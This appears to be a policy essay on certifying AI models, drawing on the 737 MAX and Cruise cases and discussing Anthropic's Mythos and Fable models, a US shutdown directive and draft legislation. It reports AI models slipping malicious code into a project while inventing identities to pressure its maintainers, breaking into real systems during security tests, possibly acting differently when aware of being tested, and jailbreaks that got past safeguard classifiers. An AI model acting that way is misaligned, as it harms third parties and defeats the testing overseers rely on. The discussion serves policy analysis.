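When the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again, it relied on engineers having traced both crashes to a cause they could inspect and remove. It did not require a long run of flights without a crash. By the rule of three, it would have needed 30 million of them to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate was below 1 in 10 million. An AI developer whose model misbehaves for unknown reasons can't offer the kind of evidence the FAA relied on.

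### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held permits from two California agencies. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

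On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that the car had misread the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over is normally the safe response.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not told officials what it showed.

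In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to correct their response after a collision. The recall did not restore the permits, because the DMV had set no end date for the suspension and had other concerns that Cruise needed to resolve. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers, and it resumed some supervised driving in 2024. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

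A regulator can check a software fix fairly quickly but has more trouble deciding whether to believe a company's next incident report. Cruise's honesty had become part of the safety evidence, as Volkswagen's had in the case of its emissions software. The DMV's earlier request that Cruise halve its fleet had been a useful intermediate step because it reduced the public's exposure while Cruise continued to collect evidence.

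### What stands in for a certificate for general AI models

No authority certifies the most capable general-purpose models. The EU requires their providers to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can ask providers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine providers that refuse, but it does not approve models before release. According to Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53, the law gives legal force to practices that leading developers had already adopted, such as publishing safety frameworks. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access. Depp notes in *Certified Uncertain* that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences.

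Developers decide for themselves when to release a model, under their own frameworks. Outside evaluators can challenge the decision only if they get access. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute access beforehand, the first time the company had left the institute out of a frontier release. Even investigators a company invites may not see everything. According to Depp, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site examining the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but had no direct access to the main model involved.

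Evaluators and developers can also disagree about the same evidence. In July the institute ran a test in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainers. Anthropic replayed the scenario and found that its newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that awareness of being tested explained the improvement, but the institute thought the cause was unclear because the newer models mentioned being evaluated far more often. Since there is no certifying authority, the developer decides whether to release the next model based on its own interpretation of the evidence.

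Incident reports are useful later, but first accounts can be wrong. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and suggested that the models had believed the targets were simulated. In September the company concluded that it had trusted the models' explanations too much and that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no warning of this behaviour from its audits before release.

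### From Claude Mythos to Claude Fable

Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos show how a developer revises a judgement when nobody issues certificates. In April 2026 the company limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, the first model of that class available to ordinary customers (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*).

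Anthropic had added safeguards, chiefly smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. It had not decided that the hacking ability was harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. Anthropic gave a small group of partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

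Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* calls this the first time the federal government had intervened to shut down a deployed frontier AI system. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that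 media reports mentioned fears of unauthorised Chinese access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specifics and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If those findings are right, the Amazon report showed that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic had never denied, but it was little evidence that the bypass gave attackers a new ability.

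The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted routine coding work more often. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards. But blocking one technique is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop the next one. Without published conditions for restoring access, outsiders cannot tell whether officials restored it because of the classifier or because of the comparison with weaker models.

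Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. A government could use an agreed scale to state in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before it will suspend a model.

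### The American dispute over who judges the evidence

The directive came ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing. The US government could evidently stop a model without a certification system, so the dispute since then has largely been about what evidence and procedure it should need. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a transparent and fair process set out in law. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's policy framework that month also called for mandatory independent testing.

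The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would create such a process. In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The table compares the bill's text with press accounts of Anthropic's draft in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

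| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators registered with the department, without a licence |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| When examiners must report an imminent risk | Within 72 hours of finding it | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
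| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill sets no failure rate or error level, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Developers could release a model without a favourable report, so the report would not be a licence.

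To stop a model, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would need written factual findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which the directive against Fable 5 apparently did not. If officials did nothing, the restriction would end. A certificate with an expiry date instead puts the burden on the developer, because permission ends if nobody renews it.

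Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's leaked draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft.

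Brinsa reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called for a certification process in October, after describing recent incidents with AI agents as "early warning shots". Brinsa wants approval to cover a specific combination of model, permissions and controls, and the approval to be reconsidered if any of these changes. The bank's certificate works the same way. An independent certifier could also settle disagreements like the one over Anthropic's newer models, or at least make the developer respond to the less favourable interpretation before release.

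Depp opposes government certification because no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave in every setting, and prefers continuous monitoring and correction. Depp is right about the limits of testing, but they apply equally to a developer's own decision to release a model. Someone has to make that decision on incomplete evidence, and the limits of testing do not determine who should.

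Depp's arguments about incentives are stronger. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, so certification could protect them from competition. Customers may treat a certificate as a guarantee, and the certificate may weaken their legal position. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred some injury claims under state law.

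The FRONTIER Act partly answers the objection about competition by requiring licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It is weaker on liability because it would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes one reason for them to be careful. They could still lose their licences if models they had approved proved inadequate.

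### When the weights are already public

Airlines could park nearly 400 MAX aircraft, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because customers reached it through servers that the company or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch it off. Anyone can copy the model, run it without the developer's filters, and retrain it to remove its refusals. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could not delete copies already downloaded.

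An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an unconnected person who had downloaded a copy could keep using it.

Developers therefore need stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before hosting the same model themselves. Suppose a fault would cause harm for one month before the developer switched off a hosted model, but for five years if the weights were public. At the same monthly rate, the total harm would be 60 times as great. Under the bank's cost rule for release, a developer that would accept odds of a fault of 1 to 100 for the hosted model should require 1 to 6,000 before publishing the weights.

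A bank that ran its agent on published weights could still withdraw its own certificate and shut down its copy. It would know that no vendor had changed the model since the tests. But the developer could not repair the bank's copy remotely, so the bank would have to watch for newly discovered faults and install any fix itself.
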